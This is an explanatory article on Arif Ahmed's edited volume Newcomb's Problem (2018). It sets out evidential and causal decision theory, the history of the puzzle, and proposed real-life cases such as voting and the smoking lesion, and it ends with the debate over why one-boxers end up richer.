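# Arif Ahmed's Introduction to Newcomb's Problem (Cambridge University Press, 2018)

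## What the introduction is, and the problem it introduces

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and nothing if it expected the agent to two-box. One-boxing seems to be the way to become a millionaire, but two-boxing seems to be the way to get $1,000 more than whatever the opaque box already holds. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about which choice is rational.

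Arif Ahmed, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, edited *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), a collection of new essays on the puzzle, and wrote its 18-page introduction for readers new to the subject. In a review also titled *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer judged that such readers could get up to speed quickly by reading the introduction, and thought the book would suit social scientists, psychologists and political theorists as well as philosophers.

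### The volume and its editor

Cambridge University Press published the book in Classic Philosophical Arguments, a series in which each volume covers one argument. Other volumes cover Pascal's wager, the brain in a vat and the prisoner's dilemma. The publisher calls Ahmed's volume the first collection on Newcomb's problem since 1985, and says the problem bears on matters including free will, the direction of causation and the psychology of voting. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a 2019 review for *Economics and Philosophy*, Gallow reports that Ahmed also discusses voting in the introduction, noting that some voters may face a version of the problem at every election.

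Ten chapters follow the introduction. José Luis Bermúdez asks whether the problem exists. Robert Grafstein, a political scientist, applies it to political and economic decisions, and Robert Stalnaker relates it to game theory. Chrisoula Andreou writes about rationality and restraint, Melissa Fusco about attitudes to past and future, and Preston Greene about judging decision theories by their success. James Joyce discusses deliberation, Reuben Stern discusses causal graphs, and Huw Price and Yang Liu discuss the nature of causation. In the remaining chapter, Ahmed defends one-boxing on the ground that one-boxers end up richer.

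Ahmed therefore takes a side in the dispute he introduces. He had already published a book-length case for evidential decision theory (EDT), which philosophers usually associate with one-boxing. Its rival is causal decision theory (CDT), which they associate with two-boxing. Weirich (2015), reviewing that earlier book in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the difference as whether a rational agent should look for the option with good effects or the option that is good news. Ahmed's answer was good news, and it has not changed. In a short later book, *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), he calls EDT the theory that "gets choice right". Neither Spencer nor Gallow complains that the introduction is slanted, but both reviews pass over it quickly, so this is only weak evidence of balance. The choice of contributors is better evidence, since they include Joyce, a leading defender of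 CDT.

### The payoffs and the two arguments

The agent knows everything described above except what the predictor predicted. The agent cannot now change what is in the opaque box. The prediction and the agent's choice together allow four possible results.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

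Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who first discussed the problem in print, gave an argument for each choice. The first compares the top left cell with the bottom right. The predictor will almost certainly have foreseen my choice, so I will almost certainly get $1,000 if I take both boxes and $1,000,000 if I take one. So I should take one. The second argument compares the two choices within each column. The million is either in the box or it is not. If it is, I get $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is not, I get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Either way I get $1,000 more by taking both, so I should take both.

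Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) lists several background conditions that keep the two arguments in conflict. The agent cares only about the money and values each extra dollar equally. The game happens once, so the agent has no reputation to build. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look directly into the future; Nozick, too, set aside influence that runs backwards in time. Nozick also stopped the agent from escaping the problem by tossing a coin, stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent chooses at random. Neal finds this rule unmotivated, since players of ordinary games often randomise, but an agent in the standard case has little reason to randomise anyway.

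### Two ways of scoring an option

EDT and CDT turn Nozick's arguments into general rules. Both start from the agent's confidence in each possibility and the value the agent sets on each outcome. In an example from Ahmed's 2021 book, a bettor is 75% confident that Red Cadeaux will win a horse race and 25% confident that Dunaden will. A winning bet on Red Cadeaux is worth 8 to the bettor, a winning bet on Dunaden is worth 10, and a losing bet is worth nothing. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 6 for Red Cadeaux and 2.5 for Dunaden, so the bettor should back Red Cadeaux.

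The bet neither influences the race nor gives the bettor any clue about who will win. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is a very good clue to something it does not influence, so the theorist has to decide which probability to use in the sum.

Write A for an act, S for a state of the world, Pr for the agent's probabilities and V for value. EDT uses the probability of each state *given the act*:

EDT value of A = sum over all S of Pr(S | A) × V(S and A)

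In Newcomb's problem the two states are "the million is in the box" and "the box is empty". With a predictor who is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, the sums are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing scores far higher, and it would still score higher with a much less reliable predictor. With reliability r, one-boxing scores r × $1,000,000 and two-boxing scores $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000, so one-boxing scores higher whenever r is above 0.5005. That threshold is only 0.05 percentage points better than tossing a coin. It depends on the ratio between the prizes, and would be 0.55 if the large prize were only ten times the small one.

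The probabilities in these sums are the agent's own at the moment of choice, and they can differ from the predictor's track record. Neal takes an example from Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which a game show has an oracle who is right 99% of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Suppose she is, and knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. Then she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so even by EDT she should take both. Neal concludes that this is not a proper Newcomb problem, because in a proper one nothing else the agent knows should change her estimate of the predictor's reliability, whichever act she is considering.

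CDT uses the probability of each state with no condition attached:

CDT value of A = sum over all S of Pr(S) × V(S and A)

The states must be causally independent of the act. Let p be the agent's confidence that the million is in the box.

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected value of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher, whatever probability p the agent gives to the million being in the box. An agent who is 99% sure the million is there values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $991,000, while for an agent who is 99% sure the box is empty, the values are $10,000 and $11,000. The calculation does not use the predictor's reliability.

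Decision theorists call this relation causal dominance. One act causally dominates another if it gives a better result in every state that the agent cannot affect. The restriction to such states is essential. Consider a student who reasons that she will either pass tomorrow's exam or fail it, that in both cases she would rather have had the evening off, and that she should therefore not revise. This reasoning is plainly bad, but causal and evidential decision theorists explain why differently. The causal theorist objects that revising helps to bring about a pass, so she may not hold passing and failing constant. The evidential theorist objects that a pass is more likely given that she revises. Both objections apply to the exam, but only the evidential one applies to Newcomb's problem, where the act is evidence about the state but has no effect on it.

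The restriction on states also means that a causal decision theorist cannot use "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as the states. The prediction already exists, so the agent's present choice determines whether it is right or wrong, and neither state holds independently of the act. Applying the CDT formula to them anyway, with a 99% probability that the predictor is right, would give $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT.

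One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which probability an agent should use. Two-boxers can appeal to a friend who sees into the opaque box from behind. Whatever she sees, she will hope that the agent takes both boxes. One-boxers can reply that the agent is not the friend and has to act on the evidence available in front of the boxes, which includes the act itself. Ahmed's slogan for EDT is "Do what you most want to learn that you will do", and nobody who wants money would prefer to learn that they are about to take both boxes. Causal decision theorists have to accept this. As Gallow summarises Fusco's chapter, causalists will gladly keep the extra $1,000 and then be distressed to learn that they kept it. Fusco defends this combination. It is odd but not contradictory, because the gladness concerns what the act will do and the distress concerns what it reveals.

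### How good the predictor has to be

Ahmed writes in the introduction that the predictor has "almost always" been right. According to Neal, he uses 90% where he needs a figure. At 90%, one-boxing has an EDT value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Nozick, who wanted a more reliable predictor, thought it crucial that its predictions be almost certain to be correct. He presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% reliable.

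Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about people here, and that many would still take one box if the predictor were right 60% of the time. Gallow's version of the puzzle uses that figure. An evil genius has given you an envelope containing a cheque, and you can now choose whether to give her £1,000. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay, and for £1,000 otherwise. You want her to lose as much money as possible, and she is right about 60% of people. According to EDT, you should pay, since paying is worth £599,400 and refusing £400,600. According to CDT, you should keep your money, since you already have the cheque. Giving cash to someone who can no longer do anything for you feels stranger than leaving a box on a table, though the structure is the same. Some of the appeal of one-boxing may therefore come from how Nozick's story presents it.

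Accuracy of 60% is enough for the theories to conflict, but many versions have a near-perfect predictor. One reason is that an agent who is told the predictor fails with one person in ten can easily imagine being that person. As Neal points out, it is much harder to believe that one belongs to a special 0.01%.

### From William Newcomb to the 2018 volume

The puzzle is named after William Newcomb (1927–1999), a mathematical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. According to *Newcomb's Problem of Free Will* (2010), a set of lecture slides from TU Delft, he posed it in 1960 to probe his own lapsed religious belief. Nozick learnt it from him and published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" in 1969, in a collection of essays honouring the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. Martin Gardner, who wrote about recreational mathematics, introduced it to a wide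 public in 1974.

Nozick's title points to what philosophers first found disturbing. Most of them knew decision theory from Richard Jeffrey's work, which used the EDT formula, weighting each possible payoff by the agent's confidence in getting it given the act. According to *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and the principle of dominance. The two were equally respected, but nobody could keep both in this case, and there was not yet a rival formula. Nozick himself favoured taking both boxes.

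The rival theory was developed over the next dozen years. In a 1978 paper on "two kinds of expected utility", Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed weighting outcomes by the probability that they *would* follow *if* the agent performed the act. This differs from the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. If the box is empty, it would still be empty if I left the $1,000 behind, however strongly my leaving it would suggest that the box is full. David Lewis gave the idea another form in 1981. He divided the possibilities into what he called dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does. Two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem, one for a full box and one for an empty box. Lewis insisted that the agent weight them by their unconditional probabilities, and the CDT formula above follows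 his pattern.

Newcomb's problem began as a puzzle about a single case, but once there were two developed theories of rational choice, it became a test between them. Campbell and Sowden's *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation* (1985) collected the main papers and paired the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Lewis had argued in 1979 that the dilemma is itself a Newcomb problem. Terence Horgan called his chapter in the 1985 book "Newcomb's problem: a stalemate". By the time Ahmed published *Evidence, Decision and Causality* in 2014, most philosophers who took a side favoured causal decision theory over the evidential theory he defended.

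### How opinion divides

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students and found that almost everyone thought the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was, each half thinking the other was "just being silly". David Bourget and David Chalmers later put the question to professional philosophers in a broad survey published in 2014. Spencer reports that roughly 55% of respondents took a stand, of whom about 40% were one-boxers and 60% two-boxers. Two-boxers were therefore about a third of all respondents and one-boxers a little over a fifth, while the largest group had no settled view. The majority for CDT among those who took a stand is a long way from consensus, and Neal, writing in 2026, finds that there is still no consensus after 57 years.

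There is some evidence that people outside philosophy lean towards one-boxing. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 experimental subjects that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The first box held 20 points and the second held either 250 or nothing. The subjects were told that 92% of those who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17% of those who took both. On these figures one-boxing has an EDT value of 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. In the experiment, 65% took only the second box. Neal has several reservations about treating this as a real Newcomb problem. The program did not exist, the stakes were around a dollar, and the subjects had little time to think, having answered dozens of other questions in about 40 minutes. It would be rash to compare the 65% with the philosophers' 40% and infer that training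 in philosophy turns people into two-boxers.

### What counts as the problem

Some of the disagreement is about what the problem is. Gallow found that the contributors to Ahmed's volume use the name "Newcomb's problem" inconsistently, and expected this to confuse newcomers. Joyce sets five conditions that together guarantee that EDT and CDT recommend different choices. Price and Liu drop an assumption most people make, that the agent has no causal influence over the opaque box. They favour a theory on which, roughly, a cause is something it would be rational to do for the sake of its effect. If one-boxing is a good strategy for getting the million, then on this theory one-boxing *causes* the million to be there, even though the predictor acted yesterday. CDT then recommends one-boxing, as EDT does, so the two theories no longer conflict.

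A causal decision theorist can reject this view of causation and insist that causal relations are objective. Price and Liu then ask why objective causal relations should govern rational choice. Spencer suggests that they should because a rational agent tries to maximise the value that an option would actually produce, and in Newcomb's problem the agent *knows* that two-boxing would produce $1,000 more. He leaves open whether that conception of value can be defended.

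Stern argues instead that the two camps disagree more about what choosing is than about the principles of rational choice. If an agent can form an intention that no predictor could have foreseen, the choice is no longer evidence about what is in the opaque box, and even EDT recommends taking both boxes. If every intention is predictable, EDT recommends taking one. Gallow's objection, which seems decisive, is that predictability matters to the evidential decision theorist, but the causal decision theorist takes both boxes whether or not anyone could have predicted the choice. So two people could agree completely about how human choices come about and still disagree about how many boxes to take.

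Bermúdez's definition has the most drastic consequence. He counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it, and he argues that none of the real-life decisions proposed so far meets this condition.

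## Voters and Calvinists: whether Newcomb problems occur in ordinary life

If Bermúdez is right, evidential and causal decision theorists have been arguing only about imaginary choices. Ahmed's introduction makes the problem look much more common. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), a blog post that quotes the introduction at length, says Ahmed sees the problem as a conflict between acting for good effects and acting for good news. The two can conflict without any predictor, and one of Ahmed's candidate examples is voting in an election.

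### The voter's sums

One vote almost never decides a large election, so someone who votes only to get her candidate elected seems to be wasting her time. But Gallow, crediting Ahmed's introduction, notes that her being on her way to the polls is evidence that people like her are going too, and so that her candidate will win.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a win is worth $10,000 to her and that voting costs her $10 worth of time. Her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Because she takes her own turnout as a sign of turnout among people like her, she is also one percentage point more confident of winning given that she votes than given that she stays at home. Compared with staying at home, voting is then worth:

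CDT: 0.0000001 × $10,000 − $10 = −$9.999

EDT: 0.01 × $10,000 − $10 = $90

CDT recommends staying at home and EDT recommends voting. CDT would recommend voting only if her chance of deciding the result were above one in a thousand. EDT recommends it if her vote raises her confidence by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The one-point rise is the weak part of this example. It has to be a rise in her confidence that her side will *win*, and high turnout alone does not justify that. If she is voting because the weather is fine, the other party's supporters probably are too. Her vote has to be a sign of something her side has and the other side lacks, such as enthusiasm for the candidate.

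She may also know most of this already. By polling day she has seen similar people vote in earlier elections, read the turnout figures, or heard a friend say he has voted, and her own vote adds little to that evidence. *'Rationality' of voting in elections* raises this objection. It reduces the number but doesn't show that it is zero, and at these stakes a small number is enough.

Grafstein, the political scientist in Ahmed's volume, defended an evidential account of turnout in 1991. Wikisum's *Grafstein*, anonymous student notes on his article, records an analogy he used. A man wants to intercept a colleague on the way to work, and their tastes are nearly identical. His best plan is to ask himself which route he would take from the colleague's house. Similarly, a member of a political group can treat her own decision as a sign of what the group will do, and the group is large enough to change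 the result.

The notes also contain a good objection. The man finds his colleague by taking the road he actually prefers. If he forced himself down a road he disliked, he would have no reason to expect the colleague there. Likewise, a supporter who would rather stay at home, but makes herself vote for the sake of the good news, seems to learn nothing about other reluctant supporters, unless they are overruling their reluctance by the same reasoning. In that case her vote is evidence about them. So the evidential case for voting is strongest for people who think that others reason as they do, and weaker for people who merely share the others' tastes.

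### Calvinists, central banks and prisoners

A Calvinist believes that God settled long ago who will be saved, and that virtuous conduct is a sign of being among them. Faced with a temptation, she can reason that she is already either saved or damned, and that she would enjoy giving in either way. But resisting would be evidence that she is saved. If she values salvation highly enough, she should resist according to EDT, even if resisting is only very slight evidence of it. According to CDT, she should give in. Gallow gives this case alongside the voter's, and according to thiagovscoelho the introduction lists it too. The theology need not be true, as Gallow points out, because both theories evaluate acts by the agent's own beliefs.

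The introduction's list also includes monetary policy. If the public expects a central bank to expand the money supply, wages and prices rise in advance. Expanding then produces inflation, and holding back produces a recession, which is worse. If the public expects restraint, expanding temporarily raises employment, so expanding looks better either way. But if the public is good at anticipating the bank, a bank that expands will nearly always get inflation without the extra jobs. The theory of rational expectations holds that the public does anticipate policy well, and Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called it a "perfect example" of a practical Newcomb problem.

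Grafstein thinks Newcomb problems are common in ordinary life. In the University of Georgia's *Philosophical Thought Experiment Sheds Light on Why Some Choose to Vote*, he says that the problem "isn't an esoteric issue" and bears on many political and social decisions, above all voting. In his chapter, he argues that it arises wherever people's behaviour is interdependent.

Ahmed was more cautious in his 2014 book. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a commentary on one of its chapters, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that Ahmed rejected most of the supposedly realistic examples. He kept only versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which each prisoner is confident that the other reasons alike, so that staying loyal is evidence that the other will stay loyal. An election can still qualify, because Ahmed suggested in the book that it may be a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The longer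 list in the 2018 introduction covers examples that people have proposed, and Ahmed need not accept all of them.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The best-known everyday example began as an objection to EDT. Suppose that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that the two are correlated because one gene causes both. Ahmed calls this the Fisher smoking case, after the statistician Ronald Fisher, who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer; other writers call it the smoking lesion. You would enjoy smoking, but you care much more about your health, and you do not know whether you have the gene. Smoking would be evidence that you have it, so EDT seems to imply that you should not smoke. Almost everyone thinks this is bad advice, because giving up cigarettes would not remove the gene.

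The tickle defence is the standard reply on behalf of EDT. It starts with how the gene makes people smoke. Presumably the gene gives them an urge, the "tickle", and you can tell whether you have an urge.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Of 1,000 people, 100 have the gene, and all of them feel the urge. Of the other 900, 100 also feel the urge. Among people with the urge, 80% smoke, whether or not they have the gene, and nobody else smokes.

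| | With the gene | Without the gene | Share with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smokers | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| All non-smokers | 20 | 820 | about 2% |
| Non-smokers who feel the urge | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Smoking would be very bad news for someone who knew nothing about her own urges, since it would raise her probability of having the gene from about 2% to 50%. But if she knows that she has the urge, her probability is already 50% whether she smokes or not, so smoking is the rational choice under EDT, as it is under CDT.

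The defence assumes that the gene works through desire. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, suggested a version in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. According to Schwarz, Ahmed answered that the agent's real choice is then whether to *try* to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the gene, so EDT allows it. Schwarz accepts this answer.

The other assumption, that people know their own desires, is harder to defend. Ahmed himself, following Lewis, says in the introduction that subconscious desires can motivate people just as familiar ones do, and that "we cannot simply assume away" this possibility. Schwarz uses it to build a case in which the gene causes a desire so strong that carriers prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it, and you do not know whether you have this desire. Carriers always smoke, so abstaining would be excellent news, and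 EDT tells you to abstain. Schwarz is not sure that the story is coherent. It is certainly strained, because an overwhelming desire should be among the easiest to notice. A mild, unrecognised desire would be more realistic, but it would make the act weaker evidence.

The defence does not carry over easily to the other examples. A Calvinist may think that the saved and the damned feel the same temptations and differ only in whether they give in. Only the act itself, and not the temptation, would then be evidence of whether she is saved. For voters, whether the defence works depends on why turnout is correlated. If similar people vote because they share an enthusiasm, a voter can notice her own enthusiasm before she goes out to vote. If they vote because they reach the same conclusion from the same considerations, she may not have the evidence until she finishes deliberating.

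### Bermúdez's case against real examples

Bermúdez thinks the tickle defence works against both the medical and the economic examples. As Gallow explains the argument, before she acts, an agent in a realistic case can gather all the readily available information about what was predicted. Her act then gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so the probability of each state given the act equals its unconditional probability, and EDT and CDT agree.

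Bermúdez also answers the worry about hidden desires. The agent in the smoking case needs to know only that she likes the idea of smoking, and the payoff table already contains that information. Bermúdez argues, in a passage that thiagovscoelho quotes, that Newcomb's problem is a *first-person* dilemma. The agent must know her own probabilities and values so that she can work out both recommendations herself. If she does not know what she wants, an observer may still see that the theories conflict in her situation, but she is not facing Newcomb's problem.

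The answer protects Bermúdez's definition but makes it less interesting. Schwarz points out that decision theory requires people to choose the best act given the beliefs and desires they actually have, and that they can do this without knowing what those are. If so, EDT and CDT can still disagree about what an imperfectly self-aware person should do, and one of them will be wrong, whether or not we call her situation a Newcomb problem. Spencer states the chapter's thesis as a claim about *ideal* agents, and most voters and smokers are not ideal.

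Schwarz also describes an experiment that would be hard for Bermúdez to explain away. The situation is not an ordinary one, but it requires no supernatural predictor. You have swallowed a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter offers you a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque box that holds $1,000 or nothing, and any money you take goes to your favourite charity. He says that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he filled the opaque box only if you one-boxed then. You have often watched him predict other people's choices correctly. Those people could be actors, since only your beliefs matter, and Schwarz thinks that many people would be more than 80% confident that the story was true. You cannot look up what you did yesterday or work it out from your wish to raise money for charity, so your best evidence is what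 you decide now.

Bermúdez says that in a true prisoner's dilemma each player must treat the other's choice as independent of their own. On his view, once the prisoners are confident that they reason alike, each is in effect choosing against a fixed background rather than playing a game. This may show that Lewis was wrong to equate the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem. But two prisoners who reason alike could still face a Newcomb problem, even if game theorists would not call it a prisoner's dilemma.

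Bermúdez more or less concedes this about voting, which he discusses only in a footnote. The invented election figures meet the first two of the five conditions in his definition.

| | Her candidate wins | Her candidate loses |
|---|---|---|
| She votes | $9,990 | −$10 |
| She stays at home | $10,000 | $0 |

Staying at home is better than voting whatever the result, and voting and winning is better than staying at home and losing. The third condition, that the act has no influence on the result, holds almost exactly. The fourth is that the result depends *probabilistically* on the act, and the fifth is that EDT and CDT disagree.

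Bermúdez doubts that real voters are like this. Many feel loyalty or obligation, or value voting for what it symbolises, so staying at home may not be better for them in either column. He also doubts that people treat their votes as evidence. Ahmed had cited a survey from Canada's 1992 referendum, in which students planning to vote Yes expected a higher Yes vote than students planning to vote No. Bermúdez replies that the students may have been joining the side they expected to win. These are reasonable doubts about how typical such voters are, but they do not show that a voter who cares only about the result and treats her vote as evidence avoids the problem.

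thiagovscoelho goes further and argues that nobody could rationally believe they were in a Newcomb problem. To know that my act will match the prediction, the argument runs, I must either know both of them or know of a mechanism that leaves me nothing to decide. But I can be confident that a good doctor's diagnosis is correct without knowing the diagnosis or the disease. A track record can support the same confidence about a predictor.

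Whether these cases count as Newcomb problems therefore depends largely on the definition. Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence in 1982, used it to defend EDT, as Gallow notes. If EDT tells you to smoke, it does not give the bad advice its critics alleged. Bermúdez uses nearly the same reasoning to conclude that the case was never a Newcomb problem. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* uses a much broader definition, which covers any choice that correlates with an outcome other than through the act's direct physical consequences. It suggests that voting may be the most realistic case. Bermúdez could accept every fact about the voter that Arbital relies on and still deny that her choice is a Newcomb problem.

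### Whether a choice is an intervention

Stern approaches the same question through causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, an earlier state of the agent has arrows to both the prediction and the choice, which is why they match. An *intervention* sets the choice from outside the system and so removes the arrow into it. The earlier state still causes the prediction, but the choice is no longer evidence about the state or the prediction.

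If choosing is intervening, even EDT recommends two-boxing. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, suggests that this is compatible with the predictor's good record if an agent thinks of herself as one of the few exceptions, at least to the extent that the norms of rational choice apply to her. He argues that other versions of the problem rule this out because the agent should regard intervening as impossible, and that in still others she should be unsure whether she can intervene. He concludes that neither CDT nor EDT gives the rational answer in every case.

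In the election, shared grievances and a good campaign may bring similar people to the polls together. A voter can learn something about the others from her own turnout if her decision is a product of such influences, but not if it is independent of them all. Most people would guess that their decision is a product of these influences, even if it feels independent while they are making it.

Schwarz shows that an intervention in the technical sense need not be an exercise of ordinary agency. Random electromagnetic fluctuations could break the link between an agent's earlier state and the number of boxes she takes. They would count as interventions, but they would not be anything she did, and she would have no control over them. It would be odd to judge her options by what such fluctuations would bring about.

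Gallow objects that CDT recommends two-boxing whether or not the choice is predictable, and this objection applies equally to the election. With the invented figures above, a causal decision theorist stays at home even if her turnout perfectly predicts everybody else's. Predictability matters to Stern because his own theory is a hybrid that, like EDT, uses the evidence an act gives, but does so within a known causal structure.

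### Whether one-boxing causes the money to be there

Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, build their case on an example that the British philosopher Michael Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. This continues for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!" so that the envelope should not contain a bill, even though someone sealed it the day before. Price and Liu turn the example into a Newcomb problem by adding a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", so that the man would be tuppence better off if he kept quiet, whatever is in the envelope.

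A causal decision theorist will say that saying "Click!" does not cause the bill to be absent. Price and Liu ask how she knows. She may say that causes never come after their effects, but then she has to explain why a rational person should follow a rule about timing when ignoring it works so well. Or she may say that a cause is whatever it makes sense to do for the sake of the effect. Then she has to decide whether saying "Click!" makes sense before she can say what causes what, so she cannot use CDT to decide.

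Price and Liu compare Newcomb's problem with a bet on a fair coin. If a reliable crystal ball shows that the coin will land tails, accepting an even bet on heads would be foolish. Lewis treated the crystal ball as an exception to the rule that confidence should follow chance. The philosopher Ned Hall kept the rule and said that the chances were strange. Both would refuse the bet. Price and Liu think that one can likewise treat Newcomb's problem as an exception to CDT or say that causation is strange there. Either way, they think, one-boxing is rational. They liken the two-boxer to somebody who sees tails in the crystal ball but bets on heads because the coin is fair.

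Their view does not treat every correlation as a cause. People who gave up smoking *in order to* avoid the gene would have it as often as those who carried on, so they would lose the pleasure and gain nothing, whereas people who one-box in order to get the million do get it. For elections, the test is whether people who vote in order to make victory more likely are on the winning side more often. The objection to Grafstein about reluctant voters suggests that they will not be if turnout simply follows inclination, but they may be if their fellow supporters reason as they do.

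Spencer replies that a rational agent tries to maximise the value an option would *actually* produce. This reply draws on *Why Take Both Boxes?*, where Spencer and Wells want an argument for two-boxing that doesn't use the usual causal dominance principle, which they think has counterexamples. Spencer adds that, by an argument of Lewis's, maximising expected actual value is inconsistent with EDT even if actual value is not a causal notion.

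Price and Liu could answer Spencer, because they dispute claims about what *would* happen as well as claims about causes. Their one-boxer says that if she had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have been poorer. Spencer's reply works only if she is wrong. Most people judge that the contents of a sealed box would have been the same whatever she did, which favours Spencer. But Price and Liu can ask why that judgement should guide choice when those who ignore it end up with the million.

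## The richer one-boxers: whether success shows who chose well

The greater wealth of one-boxers is the basis of the best-known argument for their choice, the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, notes that it is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed's 2014 book discusses at any length, and Ahmed took it up again in his own chapter of the 2018 volume. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version that Ahmed and Price published in 2012. Slightly shortened, it runs:

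1. One-boxers make more money on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

Nobody disputes that one-boxing has the higher average return, and Ahmed and Price conclude from this that it is rational. But Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that one-boxers cannot simply add that the rational option is the one with the highest average return. Average return in this sense is the same as the EDT value, so a causal decision theorist would reject the premise. Wells thinks the argument works better as the claim that one-boxers end up richer and the best explanation is that they choose better.

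### Riches for the irrational

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis explained the difference in wealth another way. By the time the two-boxers chose, there was no million for them to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". One-boxers are rich because the predictor rewards people who will leave $1,000 behind.

Wells supports this explanation with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Each month blue-eyed Blue takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is much richer, but would get another $1,000 each month by taking both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is the same, with some feature of the brain in place of eye colour. People with that feature tend to one-box, and the predictor gives a million to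 people who have it.

The comparison is imperfect because Blue and Green know their own eye colour. They have different expectations about the opaque box before they decide, and their choices give them no further evidence about it. As Wells acknowledges, EDT therefore recommends two-boxing to both of them. Players in Newcomb's problem, however, do not know which kind of brain they have until they are choosing. An evidential decision theorist can agree that it is unfair to compare people who start with different evidence and still think it fair to compare one-boxers with two-boxers.

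Lewis had hoped both sides would accept that a good enough predictor can reward irrational choices, whichever theory of rationality is true, but he found that one-boxers need not accept it. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is two-boxing, then two-boxing becomes excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. The same happens if the choice is one-boxing. The announcement therefore contradicts itself, and followers of EDT can never foresee that the predictor will richly reward the choice they think irrational. Lewis called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently treat their riches as strong evidence that they chose well, while two-boxers can consistently deny that the riches are any evidence of this.

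### Ahmed's two kinds of opportunity

Ahmed's chapter begins from the causal decision theorist's demand that we compare only people who had the same opportunities. He accepts the demand but disputes what counts as an opportunity. Spencer quotes Ahmed's two definitions. An agent has a *C-opportunity* to get a prize if she gets it because of something she does, or if acting differently would have got it for her or given her a real chance of getting it. A proposition is an *E-opportunity* for an agent who is still deliberating if her confidence that it is true depends on what she currently intends to do.

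Suppose that 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play, and that the predictor is right about 90 people in each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 90 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people get $0 | 90 people get $1,000 |
| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

If we group people by C-opportunities, we compare one-boxers with two-boxers within each of the first two rows. Everyone in the first row could have had at least a million, and nobody in the second could have had more than $1,000. In both rows the two-boxers are $1,000 richer. They average less overall only because most of them are in the second row.

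Grouping people by E-opportunities puts all 200 in one group, because each person, while deliberating, is much more confident of getting the million if she intends to take one box than if she intends to take both. The fair comparison is then between the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, and one-boxers average $799,000 more.

Spencer objects that we could improve people's E-opportunities by deluding them. Even if it were impossible for poor Americans to become rich, we could give them the E-opportunity of becoming rich by convincing them that hard work would do it. Ahmed could answer this by counting only well-founded confidence, which players of Newcomb's problem have, because they have seen the predictor's record and nobody has deceived them. But that answer doesn't address Spencer's simpler point that somebody choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 seems to have better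 opportunities than somebody choosing between nothing and $1,000, whatever either of them believes.

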